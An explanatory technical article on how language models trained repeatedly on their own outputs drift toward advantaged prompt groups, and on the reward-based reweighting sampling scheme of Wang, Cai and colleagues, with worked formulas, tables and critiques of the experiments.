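# Reweighting sampled training data to counter group imbalance in self-trained language models

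## How a language model is trained on its own outputs, and how prompt groups become unequal

Reweighting sampled training data is a way to keep a language model from drifting when its developer repeatedly trains it on its own outputs. Without a correction, the model can become skewed toward the kinds of request it already handles well or receives most often. The developer corrects for this by controlling how many training examples each kind of request contributes, and by scoring the model's responses so that the better ones enter the training set. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), presented at that year's annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, combines the two controls in a single scheme.

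### Prompts, responses and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Drawing tokens one after another from those probabilities produces a passage, called the response. A base model, which has had only its first training on a huge body of text, tends to continue a document rather than reply to a person. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a base model continuing an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of legislation and calendar trivia. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

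Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest form of that further training. The developer assembles pairs, each a prompt x with a response y worth imitating, and adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it assigns those responses a higher probability. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is an average over a dataset D of n pairs:

L(D; θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(x, y; θ)

Here ℓ is large when the model assigns y a low probability given x. The average weights every pair equally, so if four fifths of the pairs concern one subject, that subject gets four fifths of the weight. The formula is the same whether a person or an earlier version of the model wrote y, so it can also be used to train a model on its own outputs.

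### One turn of the loop

In a self-training loop, each version of a model learns from responses produced by the previous version. Each pass through the loop is called a generation, numbered t. In generation t, the developer collects prompts, samples responses to them from the current model M_(t−1), filters the responses, and trains on the remaining dataset D_t to obtain M_t. The developer then deploys M_t, and the next batch of prompts comes in.

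Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, ran this cycle on puzzles whose solutions a program can check. They gave a small model, Qwen3 4B, 1,000 tasks in each of three domains, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The program discarded invalid solutions. The researchers combined the valid ones with those from earlier generations, kept only the shortest solution to each task, and fine-tuned the model on the result. After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in two domains and 401% in the third. The model was tested on the same tasks that supplied its training data, so these figures measure improvement on those tasks only. Still, a model can clearly improve by training on its own outputs when the filter adds information the model lacked, in this case which solutions were valid.

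Training loops without a reliable filter have produced worse results. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), an early study of the self-consuming training loop, found that quality improved at first but the output later degraded. Fresh human data slowed the degradation but did not prevent it.

The usual filter is rejection sampling, in which the developer samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and trains the model only on those that score best or pass a test. Each response's score is called its reward, and it may come from fixed rules or from a second model trained to predict what people prefer. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four candidate responses to each. The responses to the first prompt have rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the developer keeps the first and discards the other three.

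Doing that for all five prompts gives one training pair per prompt. Lambert also describes a rule in which the developer pools all twenty candidates and keeps the five with the highest scores. The third prompt then supplies two pairs, and the fifth, whose best candidate scored only 0.6, supplies none.

### Loops in commercial products

Companies already train models on data from their products. ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. By default, OpenAI excludes data from business customers and from its API. The statement does not specify how the conversations are used in training.

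*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, the team drew prompts from logged user traffic, sampled k candidates for each, and kept the best one if its reward reached a set threshold. They rebuilt this dataset for every new version. Some candidates came from a larger sibling model, and the team mixed in other data, so the model was not trained only on its own outputs.

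Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, updated a customer-service model five times from its own failed conversations at Keeta, the food-delivery arm of the Chinese company Meituan. The share of conversations that inspectors judged bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. An outside model diagnosed the failures, and the training method was more elaborate than plain fine-tuning, but their reason for training the model on its own conversations applies more generally. Once a company retires the bought-in model it started with, new conversations to train on can only come from the replacement. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report shipping a new version of the model in Cursor, a coding tool, as often as every five hours, using reinforcement learning on users' reactions.

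### Two ways for a group to lose ground

A prompt group is a set of prompts that share a trait. Wang and colleagues use three pairs of groups: news articles from right-leaning and left-leaning outlets; requests for knowledge and for creative writing; and easy mathematics problems from Chinese school examinations and hard ones from international olympiads. In each pair, the advantaged group is the one the model performs better on or receives more often, and the other is the disadvantaged group. The disadvantage ratio, r, is the disadvantaged group's share of the prompts available in a generation. With 5,000 prompts and r = 0.4, the disadvantaged group has 2,000 prompts.

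That share can shrink if users who get poor responses stop using the model. The developer then receives fewer of their prompts, and the next version learns less about serving them. This is an example of performative feedback, the effect of a deployed model on the data its developer later collects. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes the effect with the phrase "The model moves the data". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of the field, describes a "sampling feedback loop" in which the relative sizes of populations shift from one round of training to the next, until in extreme cases one disappears from the data.

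Wang and colleagues score the model on a balanced test set, separately for each group, and use a function of the two scores to set r for the next generation. The developer then draws r·n prompts from the disadvantaged group and (1 − r)·n from the advantaged one. In their main experiments, however, they lowered r linearly on a fixed schedule, because they had no access to data on how users of a live product respond. They therefore assume, plausibly, that badly served users leave, and their experiments examine the consequences of that assumption without testing it.

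Feedback of this sort need not run away. Hardt analyses a simple case in which the outcome the model must predict depends partly on a fixed signal f*, such as the quality of a video, and partly on the model's own last prediction, since a platform gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch. Retraining then follows the rule

f_(t+1) = α f* + β f_t

where α is the strength of the signal and β the strength of the feedback. If β lies between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at α f*/(1 − β), whatever the starting point. Hardt also proves something less expected: in this model, a change in how often each kind of input turns up does not alter the best predictor at all, provided no kind vanishes. The proof relies on a predictor that can fit each input separately, with unlimited data. A language model fine-tuned on a few thousand pairs has neither luxury. One set of parameters has to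 serve both groups, and the average loss tilts toward the larger.

A group's share of the training data can also shrink even if all its users stay, because its responses fail the filter more often. In Meta's procedure, a prompt adds nothing to the training set if its best candidate response scores below the threshold. Unsolved puzzles likewise added nothing in the work of Corrêa and colleagues, who expected most of the early output to be invalid plans.

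Suppose, for illustration, that 600 prompts come from the advantaged group and 400 from the disadvantaged one, and the developer samples four candidates for each. If each candidate passes independently with probability p, a prompt yields at least one usable response with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, so hard problems, where p is low, are the most likely to drop out. With p = 0.5 for the advantaged group, about 94% of its prompts yield a usable response, or roughly 560. With p = 0.1 for the disadvantaged group, the figure is about 34%, or roughly 140. The disadvantaged group's share therefore falls from 40% of the prompts to about 20% of the training data.

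The two mechanisms can reinforce each other, since a model that learns little from a group will probably continue to serve it badly. The developer can retry prompts that failed the filter, but cannot recover prompts that users never sent. In the uncorrected loops that Wang and colleagues ran, the imbalance came only from the loss of users, because they sampled one response per prompt and kept it.

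### Where each generation starts, and what it keeps

In a retraining loop, the developer fine-tunes the base model on the newest data at every generation, while in an incremental loop the developer fine-tunes the previous generation's model. Nie and colleagues used a retraining loop, starting each round of fine-tuning from the same Llama checkpoint, whereas Corrêa and colleagues used an incremental one. Wang and colleagues consider the incremental loop more realistic for a company with limited computing power or an expired licence to the original data, because it preserves what earlier versions learned. A bias in M_(t−1) reaches M_t through the generated text in either loop, but in an incremental loop it also carries over in the parameters.

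The developer must also decide whether to replace old data or accumulate it. Under replacement, the training set is D_t, which contains only the newest responses. Under accumulation, it is D_0 ∪ D_1 ∪ … ∪ D_t, where D_0 is the original human-written data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares the two for linear models, which are simple enough for proofs. The test error grows in proportion to the number of generations under replacement but stays below a fixed bound under accumulation.

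Accumulating data also slows a shift between groups. If the disadvantaged group makes up 40%, 34%, 28% and then 22% of four equally large datasets, it still makes up 31% of the accumulated set, although that share falls with each new dataset.

### Two measures of bias

Preference bias measures how much a model favors the advantaged group's content on a balanced test set. For example, suppose right-leaning news is the advantaged group. If a model continues 1,000 news articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and a classifier labels 640 of the continuations right-leaning, the score is 0.64, where 0.5 would be neutral.

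Disparate bias is the gap in accuracy between the groups. A model that solves 80% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones has a gap of 30 percentage points.

Preference bias concerns what the model tends to write and disparate bias concerns how well it performs for each group, so one can rise while the other falls. Wang and colleagues report that preference bias rose and disparate bias fell, but they measured the first on news and creative writing and the second on mathematics. A smaller accuracy gap is also not necessarily an improvement. If the model above drops to 60% on easy problems and 45% on hard ones, the gap halves but accuracy is lower for both groups.

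### What "reweighting" means

To reweight a group is to change how much it counts in training. The direct method is to multiply the loss on each of its examples by some factor. The schemes that concern self-training loops mostly change the number of examples instead, and for a pair a included twice beside a pair b included once, the sum of the losses comes out the same:

ℓ(a) + ℓ(a) + ℓ(b) = 2ℓ(a) + ℓ(b)

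Each example's weight is its group's intended share of the data divided by the group's current share. To raise a group from 20% to 50% of the data, each of its examples must count 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and every other example 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times.

The two methods are equivalent only when the developer computes every update from the whole dataset. In practice each update uses a small random batch, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the methods then differ. They trained translation models on language pairs with very unequal amounts of data, such as English–Czech with 56 million sentence pairs and English–Romanian with 600,000. Drawing the rare pair more often gave steadier updates than multiplying its loss, and the models learned faster. But they were also more prone to overfit the rare pair, fitting its few training sentences at the expense of new ones.

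Production teams also adjust counts. Nie and colleagues capped each character at 3% of the conversations they selected and reserved at least 10% of the samples for the opening turn of a conversation. In a self-training loop, the extra examples don't have to be copies, because the developer can sample several different responses to the same prompt and keep more than one.

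## What happens to group bias when nothing is corrected

Wang and colleagues first ran the loop without a quota or reward to see which way the model would drift. They call it a self-consuming performative loop because the model trains on its own output and its performance affects which prompts it receives next.

The loop starts from M_0, a base model fine-tuned on a dataset D_0 of real examples. In each later generation, the two groups' test scores, S_a and S_d, determine the disadvantage ratio, r = F(S_a, S_d). The researchers draw prompts in that ratio, sample one response to each, and fine-tune on the resulting pairs.

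In the main experiments, r falls on a fixed schedule, regardless of the scores. The disadvantaged group would lose the same number of prompts whether the model treated it well or badly. The experiments can therefore measure how a shrinking group affects the model, but they can't test whether the model's behavior changes the group's size.

### The three tasks

| Task | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Examples per generation | r | Generations |
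|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News continuation | Right-leaning outlets | Left-leaning outlets | 5,000 | 0.4 to 0.22 | 3 |
| Preference | Factual requests | Creative writing | 2,000 | 0.2 to 0 | 5 |
| Mathematics | School problems | Olympiad problems | 5,000 | 0.4 to 0.2 | 5 |

The news task uses 6,458 articles from 2012 to 2018. Wang and colleagues cut them into blocks of 256 tokens and trained the model to generate each block from the one before it. They measured preference bias with the right-lean score, the share of a model's continuations of 1,000 balanced test articles that a classifier labels right-leaning. The classifier did well on human-written articles, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.94, but its accuracy is less certain on the models' own text, which became less coherent over the generations.

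The paper's text gives 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles for D_0, but its dataset table lists the 3,000 under the advantaged group, which is right-leaning. Only the table fits the stated starting ratio of 0.4, so the text probably swaps the two numbers.

In the preference task, employees of the software company Databricks wrote the factual examples, and ChatGPT wrote the creative ones, so even the "real" data for the disadvantaged group is machine-made. The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred non-creative qualities in a response. This preference grew faster when r fell than when the model answered the same prompts again in every generation. That result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the raw preferences all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the researchers stretched that range to fill the whole scale, which makes a modest change look large. Second,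 r ends at zero, so the last model in the series trained on no creative writing. One would expect that to weaken the preference for creative qualities somewhat, whether people or a model wrote the data.

### Generated text compared with human text

In the news task, the right-lean score could rise for two reasons: the training data contains fewer left-leaning articles each time, and the model wrote the continuations itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two by repeating the runs with the same falling ratio but with human-written continuations. These are the right-lean scores for Llama3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters:

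| Loop | Training text | M_0 | M_1 | M_2 | M_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Human | 0.5587 | 0.5727 | 0.5983 | 0.5980 |
| Incremental | Generated | 0.5587 | 0.6327 | 0.6813 | 0.7136 |
| Retraining | Human | 0.5587 | 0.5638 | 0.5695 | 0.6090 |
| Retraining | Generated | 0.5587 | 0.6219 | 0.6478 | 0.6485 |

In the incremental loop, the score rose by 0.155 when the model trained on generated text and by 0.039 when it trained on human text. The shrinking ratio alone therefore accounts for about a quarter of the larger rise, and the rest appeared only when the model trained on its own writing.

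The ratio's effect is less clear in the retraining loop. By the third generation, the score had risen by 0.050 in the human-text run and 0.090 in the generated-text run, so the ratio alone would account for more than half of the rise on generated text. But most of the rise on human text came in the last step. One generation earlier, the two rises were 0.011 and 0.089, which would put the ratio's share at about an eighth. Each cell of the table is a single measurement, and a score near 0.6 from 1,000 articles has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so chance could explain a good part of the rise on human text in either loop but could not plausibly explain the rise on generated text.

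At the third generation, bias in generated text was still rising in the incremental loop but had almost stopped rising in the retraining loop. That fits with the incremental loop having an extra way to pass on bias, through the model's parameters.

Training on generated text also reduced the models' general quality. In the incremental loop, scores from a detector of incoherent text fell from 2.54 for the first model to 2.25 for the last, on a scale where clean text gets a 3 and noise gets a 0 or 1. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 58.2% to 56.5%. With human text and the same falling ratio, both measures ended slightly higher than they began.

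### Holding the ratio constant

If the shrinking group were the main cause of the bias, keeping r at its starting value should remove most of the rise. Wang and colleagues also tested this, using an older model, Llama2-7B. All the runs below use generated text. In the "reused prompts" runs, the model answers the same prompts in every generation, so r also stays constant.

| Starting r | Version of the loop | Score of M_0 | Score of M_3 | Rise |
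|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Falling ratio, new prompts | 0.5800 | 0.7399 | 0.160 |
| 0.4 | Constant ratio, new prompts | 0.5800 | 0.7461 | 0.166 |
| 0.4 | Constant ratio, reused prompts | 0.5800 | 0.7063 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | Falling ratio, new prompts | 0.6417 | 0.6931 | 0.051 |
| 0.2 | Constant ratio, new prompts | 0.6417 | 0.6782 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 | Constant ratio, reused prompts | 0.6417 | 0.6700 | 0.028 |

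With a start at 0.4, keeping the ratio constant did not help. That run ended slightly above the run with a falling ratio, and was also above it in the first and second generations.

The constant-ratio run weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that performative dynamics speed up the growth of preference bias. Their main evidence is that bias grew faster in the falling-ratio runs than in the runs with reused prompts, but the falling-ratio runs also used new prompts each time. The constant-ratio run differs from the reused-prompt runs only in its prompts, and at a starting ratio of 0.4 it reproduces the whole difference. New prompts therefore seem to matter more here than the falling ratio. One possible reason is that M_0 had already made five passes over the human continuations of the reused prompts, so its answers to them may stay closer to human text than its answers to articles it has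 never seen.

Wang and colleagues also used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measured bias in the generated training sets themselves. By the third generation, the training set scored 0.61 in the constant-ratio run, 0.60 in the falling-ratio run and 0.53 in the run with reused prompts. This scale is evidently not the right-lean score, because the human-written D_0 scores only 0.02 on it, but the three runs rank in the same order as the Llama2-7B runs that began at 0.4.

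The number of prompts from each group does not reliably indicate what the training set contains. A left-leaning article counts toward the disadvantaged group's share even if the model continues it with right-leaning text. Equal numbers may not prevent bias from growing either, since *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes growing bias in models trained on generated biographies that were balanced by occupation.

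The runs that started at r = 0.2 had more bias at the outset, as expected from a training set that is four-fifths right-leaning, but they gained much less. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model which already favors the majority has little new bias to pick up. That can't be the full explanation, because the runs that started at r = 0.4 all passed a bias of 0.70 and none of the r = 0.2 runs reached it, so they still had room to rise. The difference may be partly due to chance, since there was only one run per setting, but it is a reason not to assume that the most lopsided data produces the fastest drift.

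Right-leaning news was the majority in all of these runs, so a drift toward the majority can't be distinguished from a drift to the right that this kind of training might cause whichever side was larger. Reversing which side was the majority would separate the two explanations. The direction of drift does seem to depend on the starting material. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that political bias could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the political lean of the human data.

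### Mathematics: a smaller gap and a worse model

In mathematics, Wang and colleagues tested each model on 500 school problems and 500 olympiad problems. Over the generations, overall accuracy fell and the gap in accuracy between the two groups narrowed. Because the test set was evenly split, accuracy on the easier school problems must have fallen, though accuracy on the olympiad problems could have risen or fallen.

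The accuracy gap between groups narrows even if both lose the same proportion of their accuracy. A model that goes from 80% to 60% on easy problems and from 40% to 30% on hard ones has lost a quarter of its accuracy on each. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 30, but the model still solves hard problems at half the rate of easy ones.

The uncorrected mathematics loop was likely to reduce the model's ability because it trained the model on its single answer to each problem, right or wrong. The puzzle-solving loop of Corrêa and colleagues, by contrast, discarded invalid solutions before training. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the low quality of the generated solutions, which reduced the mathematical ability the model already had. Accuracy then fell more for the group that started with higher accuracy.

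A falling ratio can soften the damage because, as r falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the model trains on fewer of the problems it is most likely to get wrong. In line with this, the falling ratio preserved mathematical ability better than a constant ratio did when both used new prompts.

Compared with reusing the same prompts, the falling ratio slowed both the loss of accuracy and the narrowing of the gap in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but it made accuracy fall faster in the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers attribute this to larger models being more sensitive to changes in their training data, and argue that losing exposure to hard and varied problems upsets a balance they had learned. This is a conjecture based on two models from one family. As in the news task, the comparison is also flawed because the runs differ both in the ratio and in whether the prompts are new.

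### Why a model drifts when it trains on its own samples

In Hardt's idealised analysis, which assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model that trains only on its own samples learns exactly the probabilities it already had. That is, P_(t+1) = P_t, where P_t is the model's probabilities for the next token in a given context. As in his simpler model, the mix of prompts doesn't matter unless one kind disappears, which happens to creative writing at the end of the preference task.

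If a fixed fraction λ of the data is generated and the rest is new real data with probabilities P*, the model moves toward the real data:

P_t − P* = λ^t (P_0 − P*)

With 80% generated data, about half of the original error remains after three generations and about a tenth after ten. The drift that Wang and colleagues measured must come from something the idealisation leaves out, such as finite samples or an imperfect fit.

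In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) had earlier calculated how much such imperfections can add up. They imagine pictures of women in healthcare who could equally well be doctors or nurses, in a dataset that labels two-thirds of them nurses. A classifier that always picks the more likely label will label every new picture a nurse. If this doubles the size of the dataset, 83% of the pictures are then labeled nurses. A model that draws labels at random, in the proportions it learned, will label two-thirds of the new pictures nurses, so the imbalance doesn't grow, though the model mislabels more individual pictures.

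Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful, with error δ, if the average bias of the model's outputs differs from that of its training data by at most δ. The definition has to hold for any labelling of the same kinds of input. In their loop, each round adds m human-labelled and k model-labelled examples to a growing dataset, and the developer retrains on all of it. Let n_t be the size of the dataset at round t, and b_t the distance between its bias and that of the human data. Then

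b_t ≤ ((n_t − m)/n_t) · b_(t−1) + (k/n_t) · δ

The first term shrinks the old bias, because new human examples dilute it. The second is the new error that the model-labelled examples bring in. The two balance when b = (k/m)·δ. The next model can depart from its training data by another δ, so its total bias amplification never exceeds

((m + k)/m) · δ

The limit is 5δ if four-fifths of the new examples come from the model and 2δ if half do, however long the loop runs.

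The limit's usefulness depends on how small δ is, and Taori and Hashimoto found very different values across tasks. In an image task where half the pictures were dogs and the model supplied four-fifths of new labels, the share labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds. In a second task, a model labelled people in photographs of activities. Among activities with a female majority, 70% of the people in the dataset were women, but the first model already predicted 90% women. After 16 rounds of the same mixture, it predicted 97%. Predictions for activities with a male majority also became more male, so the drift in that experiment followed the local majority.

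For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, and compared two ways of generating continuations. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, while nucleus sampling draws at random from the likelier tokens. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Human continuations averaged about 0.1. Under beam search the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the theoretical limit, which can happen because beam search doesn't meet the faithfulness condition. Under nucleus sampling it rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Toxicity held steady under nucleus sampling but fell by 3 percentage points under beam search, so an unfaithful method can reduce a bias as well as increase it.

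Wang and colleagues sampled training responses from the model's full probabilities, without favoring likely tokens. On this account, that removes one source of error, but preference bias still grew quickly. δ also includes any failure of fine-tuning to reproduce the lean of its data, and five passes over 5,000 examples could easily cause such a failure.

The limit doesn't apply to their loop. It requires new human-labelled data in every round, and (m + k)/m grows without bound as m approaches zero. It also requires a fixed mix of prompts, but a falling r means the mix is changing. Without human text to correct the model, each generation starts from the previous generation's error. Keeping the earlier data in the training set slowed the rise in the news task but did not reverse it.

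Part of the measured rise may come from the test itself. Wang and colleagues sampled the training responses at random but scored bias on deterministic continuations, where the model always picks the most likely next token. As with the nurses and doctors, a small bias in the probabilities can then become a large bias in the output. The comparison with human text still holds, because they scored those runs the same way, and bias also grew in the randomly sampled training sets. But the scores don't measure the share of right-leaning text that ordinary users of a sampled model would see.

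### When someone chooses among the responses

The uncorrected loops had only one response to each prompt and kept it. If users or a reward choose among several candidates, the model's output distribution will shift even if it learns its training data perfectly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse a loop in which users pick one of K candidates and the developer trains the next model on the picks. Users are more likely to pick candidates that suit their taste.

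When K is large, each generation multiplies the odds of one kind of output against another by e^(τΔ), where Δ is the difference in their rewards and τ is how sharply users discriminate between rewards. Small advantages therefore compound over generations. With only two kinds of output and τΔ = 0.2, the kind with the higher reward grows from 60% of the total to about 92% after ten generations.

In the full model, the users' taste also moves toward whatever the model produces. Wei and colleagues prove that if all the training data consists of users' picks, an output that starts with a large enough advantage, both in the model's probabilities and in the users' taste, eventually displaces all others. Which output wins can depend on the starting point. If enough reference data, meaning examples from a fixed outside source, is mixed in, the loop reaches the same stable outcome from any starting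 point. This guarantee holds only if the share of reference data is large enough to offset the effect of the users' choices, whereas any fixed share of real data is sufficient in Hardt's loop, where nobody selects anything.

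## Reward-based reweighting sampling, step by step

Wang and colleagues propose changing one step of the loop. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and keeps a set number for each group, rather than generating and keeping a single response per prompt. Fine-tuning then proceeds as before, on a dataset of the same size.

The quota and the reward address different problems. In the news task, each generation receives fewer left-leaning articles, and the quota makes up the shortfall by taking more than one continuation of some articles. But the quota is based on prompts, so the model may still continue a left-leaning article with right-leaning text. The reward is meant to prevent this by ranking continuations that keep the article's leaning above those that drift from it.

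The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes data selection as a "hard version" of reweighting, in which an example left out has a weight of zero. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, a prompt's weight is the number of its responses that enter the training set. This number is zero or one for the advantaged group and, in the news task, usually one, two or three for the disadvantaged group.

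### The procedure

Let X_a be the advantaged group's prompts and X_d the disadvantaged group's, with |X_a| and |X_d| for their numbers. Together they make up n, the size of the previous generation's dataset. The pseudocode, which the paper labels Algorithm 3, then runs as follows:

1. Set the quotas L_a and L_d, the numbers of training examples that the two groups will supply.
2. For each advantaged prompt, sample k_a responses from M_(t−1), score them and keep the best.
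3. Pick L_a of these winners at random and put them in the new dataset, D_t.
4. For each disadvantaged prompt, sample k_d responses, score them and put them all in a pool.
5. Take the best response to every disadvantaged prompt out of the pool, then the second best to every prompt, and so on, until the places left are too few for another full pass.
6. Fill those last places at random and add the disadvantaged group's examples to D_t.

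Step 3 uses the reward to choose a response for each prompt, but not to choose which prompts to keep. This protects variety within the advantaged group. If the developer kept the L_a winners with the highest rewards, articles that are easy to continue would displace the others, as in Lambert's pooled example.

Step 5 sets no minimum score. Every disadvantaged prompt supplies at least one response, however low its best score, so the group's share of the training data can't shrink from failing a filter more often. However, some of the group's examples may be poor.

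The disadvantaged group's extra examples are different responses to the same prompts. *XDoGE* (2025), which sets weights for languages in multilingual training, instead samples the same text several times when a language's weight exceeds its share of the corpus. Reward-based reweighting still adds no new articles. In the news task, each generation makes five passes over the data, so an article with three selected continuations appears fifteen times.

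### The quota

The rule for the quotas is

L_a = |X_a|/4 + |X_d|

L_d = n − L_a

Since n = |X_a| + |X_d|, the second line simplifies to L_d = ¾|X_a|, so the disadvantaged group's quota depends on how many prompts the advantaged group has. The rule in effect swaps the two groups' numbers of places, then gives the advantaged group back a quarter of its original number.

The disadvantage ratio r appears in the pseudocode as an input, but it affects the quotas only through the numbers of prompts. With |X_a| = (1 − r)n, the disadvantaged group's share of the training data is

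L_d/n = 0.75(1 − r)

This share rises as r falls. For every 100 prompts that move from the disadvantaged group to the advantaged one, the disadvantaged group gains 75 places.

The table applies the published rule to the news task, where n = 5,000 and k = 4. The two middle rows assume that r falls from 0.4 to 0.22 in equal steps. All the quotas are calculated from the formula, not reported by Wang and colleagues.

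| r | Advantaged prompts | Disadvantaged prompts | L_a | L_d | Disadvantaged share of data | k_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,750 | 2,250 | 45% | 6 |
| 0.34 | 3,300 | 1,700 | 2,525 | 2,475 | 49.5% | 6 |
| 0.28 | 3,600 | 1,400 | 2,300 | 2,700 | 54% | 6 |
| 0.22 | 3,900 | 1,100 | 2,075 | 2,925 | 58.5% | 7 |

In the bottom row, a group with about a fifth of the prompts makes up well over half of the training data. Each of its prompts counts 2.66 times on average, compared with 0.53 times for each advantaged prompt. Of the 3,900 advantaged articles, 1,825 contribute nothing, although the developer has sampled and scored four continuations of each.

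The disadvantaged group's share, 0.75(1 − r), exceeds one half when r falls below 1/3 and approaches 75% as r nears zero, so the rule is not designed to produce an even split. Some overcorrection may be sensible. In the uncorrected news runs, bias grew even when r stayed constant, so a model that has already drifted may need more than an even split to bring it back. A developer who wanted an even split could set both quotas to n/2.

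The rule breaks down when the groups are closer to equal. At r = 0.5 there are 2,500 prompts on each side, and the formula gives the advantaged group 3,125 places. Step 2 keeps only one response per advantaged prompt, so 625 of those places stay empty. Meanwhile the disadvantaged group has 1,875 places, and its first pass alone produces 2,500 examples. Both problems begin at the same point, where a group's quota equals its number of prompts:

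0.75(1 − r) = r, so r = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

Above that value, the developer cannot fill the quotas as written. The problem does not arise in the experiments because the news task starts at 0.4, just under the limit. It would arise immediately if the groups began at 45% and 55%, and the formula would also subtract places from the group it is supposed to help.

### How many candidates to sample

The advantaged group gets k_a = k candidates per prompt, which is four in the experiments. For the disadvantaged group the number is

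k_d = floor(L_d/|X_d|) + 1 + k

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The ratio L_d/|X_d| is how many responses each prompt must supply on average. Rounding it down gives the number of full passes, and the 1 covers a prompt that also supplies a response to the last, partial pass. The final k leaves four candidates to spare, so that there is still something to choose between.

At r = 0.4, the ratio is 2,250/2,000 = 1.125. One continuation per left-leaning article fills 2,000 places and leaves 250 to fill, so k_d = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. At r = 0.22, the ratio is 2,925/1,100 ≈ 2.66. Two continuations per article fill 2,200 places and leave 725 to fill, so k_d = 2 + 1 + 4 = 7.

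The number of candidates affects how strongly the reward shapes the data. In Wei and colleagues' model, where users keep one response out of K, a larger K makes selection stricter, so less-favoured outputs disappear sooner. Keeping several responses from the same set makes selection less strict. For the disadvantaged group, Algorithm 3 both generates more candidates and keeps several of them. As the group shrinks, it keeps more responses but still discards four, so the share it keeps rises.

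This becomes much more extreme in the preference task, where r falls to zero. At r = 0.04, only 80 of the 2,000 prompts would ask for creative writing, but their responses would have to fill 1,440 places. The developer would sample 23 responses to each prompt and keep 18, so the ranking would remove only the five lowest-ranked. At r = 0, the formula for k_d divides by zero, and the quota reserves 1,500 places for a group that has no prompts. The corrected runs must have departed from the pseudocode at that point, unless they used a different schedule or stopped a generation earlier.

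At r = 0.4, the news task needs 3,000 × 4 + 2,000 × 6 = 24,000 continuations to fill 5,000 places, nearly five times as many as the uncorrected loop. The total stays between 22,800 and 24,000 throughout the schedule, because the disadvantaged group needs more candidates per article but has fewer articles. Fine-tuning takes no more compute than before.

### The reward

Each candidate response y to a prompt x receives the score

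R(x, y) = α₁·r₁(x, y) + α₂·r₂(x, y) + r₃

r₁, r₂ and r₃ are separate rules, unrelated to the disadvantage ratio r. r₁ measures the quality of the writing from 0 to 1, and r₂ indicates whether the response has the same leaning as the prompt. r₃ stands for any further rule a task might need, such as one for tone or format, but Wang and colleagues name none for the news and preference tasks. They set α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 3.

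r₁ uses the same detector of incoherent text that measured quality in the uncorrected runs. This small classifier has four labels: clean text, mild gibberish such as a sentence with broken grammar, "word salad" made of real words that mean nothing together, and plain noise. It checks only fluency, so a fluent continuation full of false statements would score as well as a true one.

r₂ depends on the cosine similarity between a vector for the candidate and a vector for the article's real continuation. This similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If it exceeds a threshold, r₂ is +1, and otherwise r₂ is −1. The paper doesn't state the threshold for this scheme, but it uses 0.5 for a simpler baseline.

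Every candidate that passes the similarity test ranks above every one that fails, because a passing candidate scores at least 0 + 3 = 3 and a failing one at most 1 − 3 = −2. Fluency only settles the order among candidates with the same r₂, so the weights don't balance leaning against fluency at three to one, as they appear to. Any α₂ above 0.5 would produce the same ranking. Fluency still couldn't outweigh leaning if r₁ used the detector's original scale of 0 to 3, since the worst passing candidate would score 3 and the best failing one 0.

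Here is an invented example with seven continuations of one left-leaning article, using 0.5 as the threshold:

| Candidate | Fluency, r₁ | Similarity to the real continuation | r₂ | R | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.62 | +1 | 3.60 | 1 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.48 | −1 | −2.05 | 4 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.71 | +1 | 3.50 | 2 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.35 | −1 | −2.10 | 5 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.44 | −1 | −2.20 | 6 |
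| F | 0.30 | 0.55 | +1 | 3.30 | 3 |
| G | 0.70 | 0.29 | −1 | −2.30 | 7 |

At r = 0.22, the first pass selects A and the second selects C. B is by far the best written, but it ranks below the barely readable F because it misses the threshold by 0.02. C is closer to the real article than A, but closeness beyond the threshold gives it no advantage.

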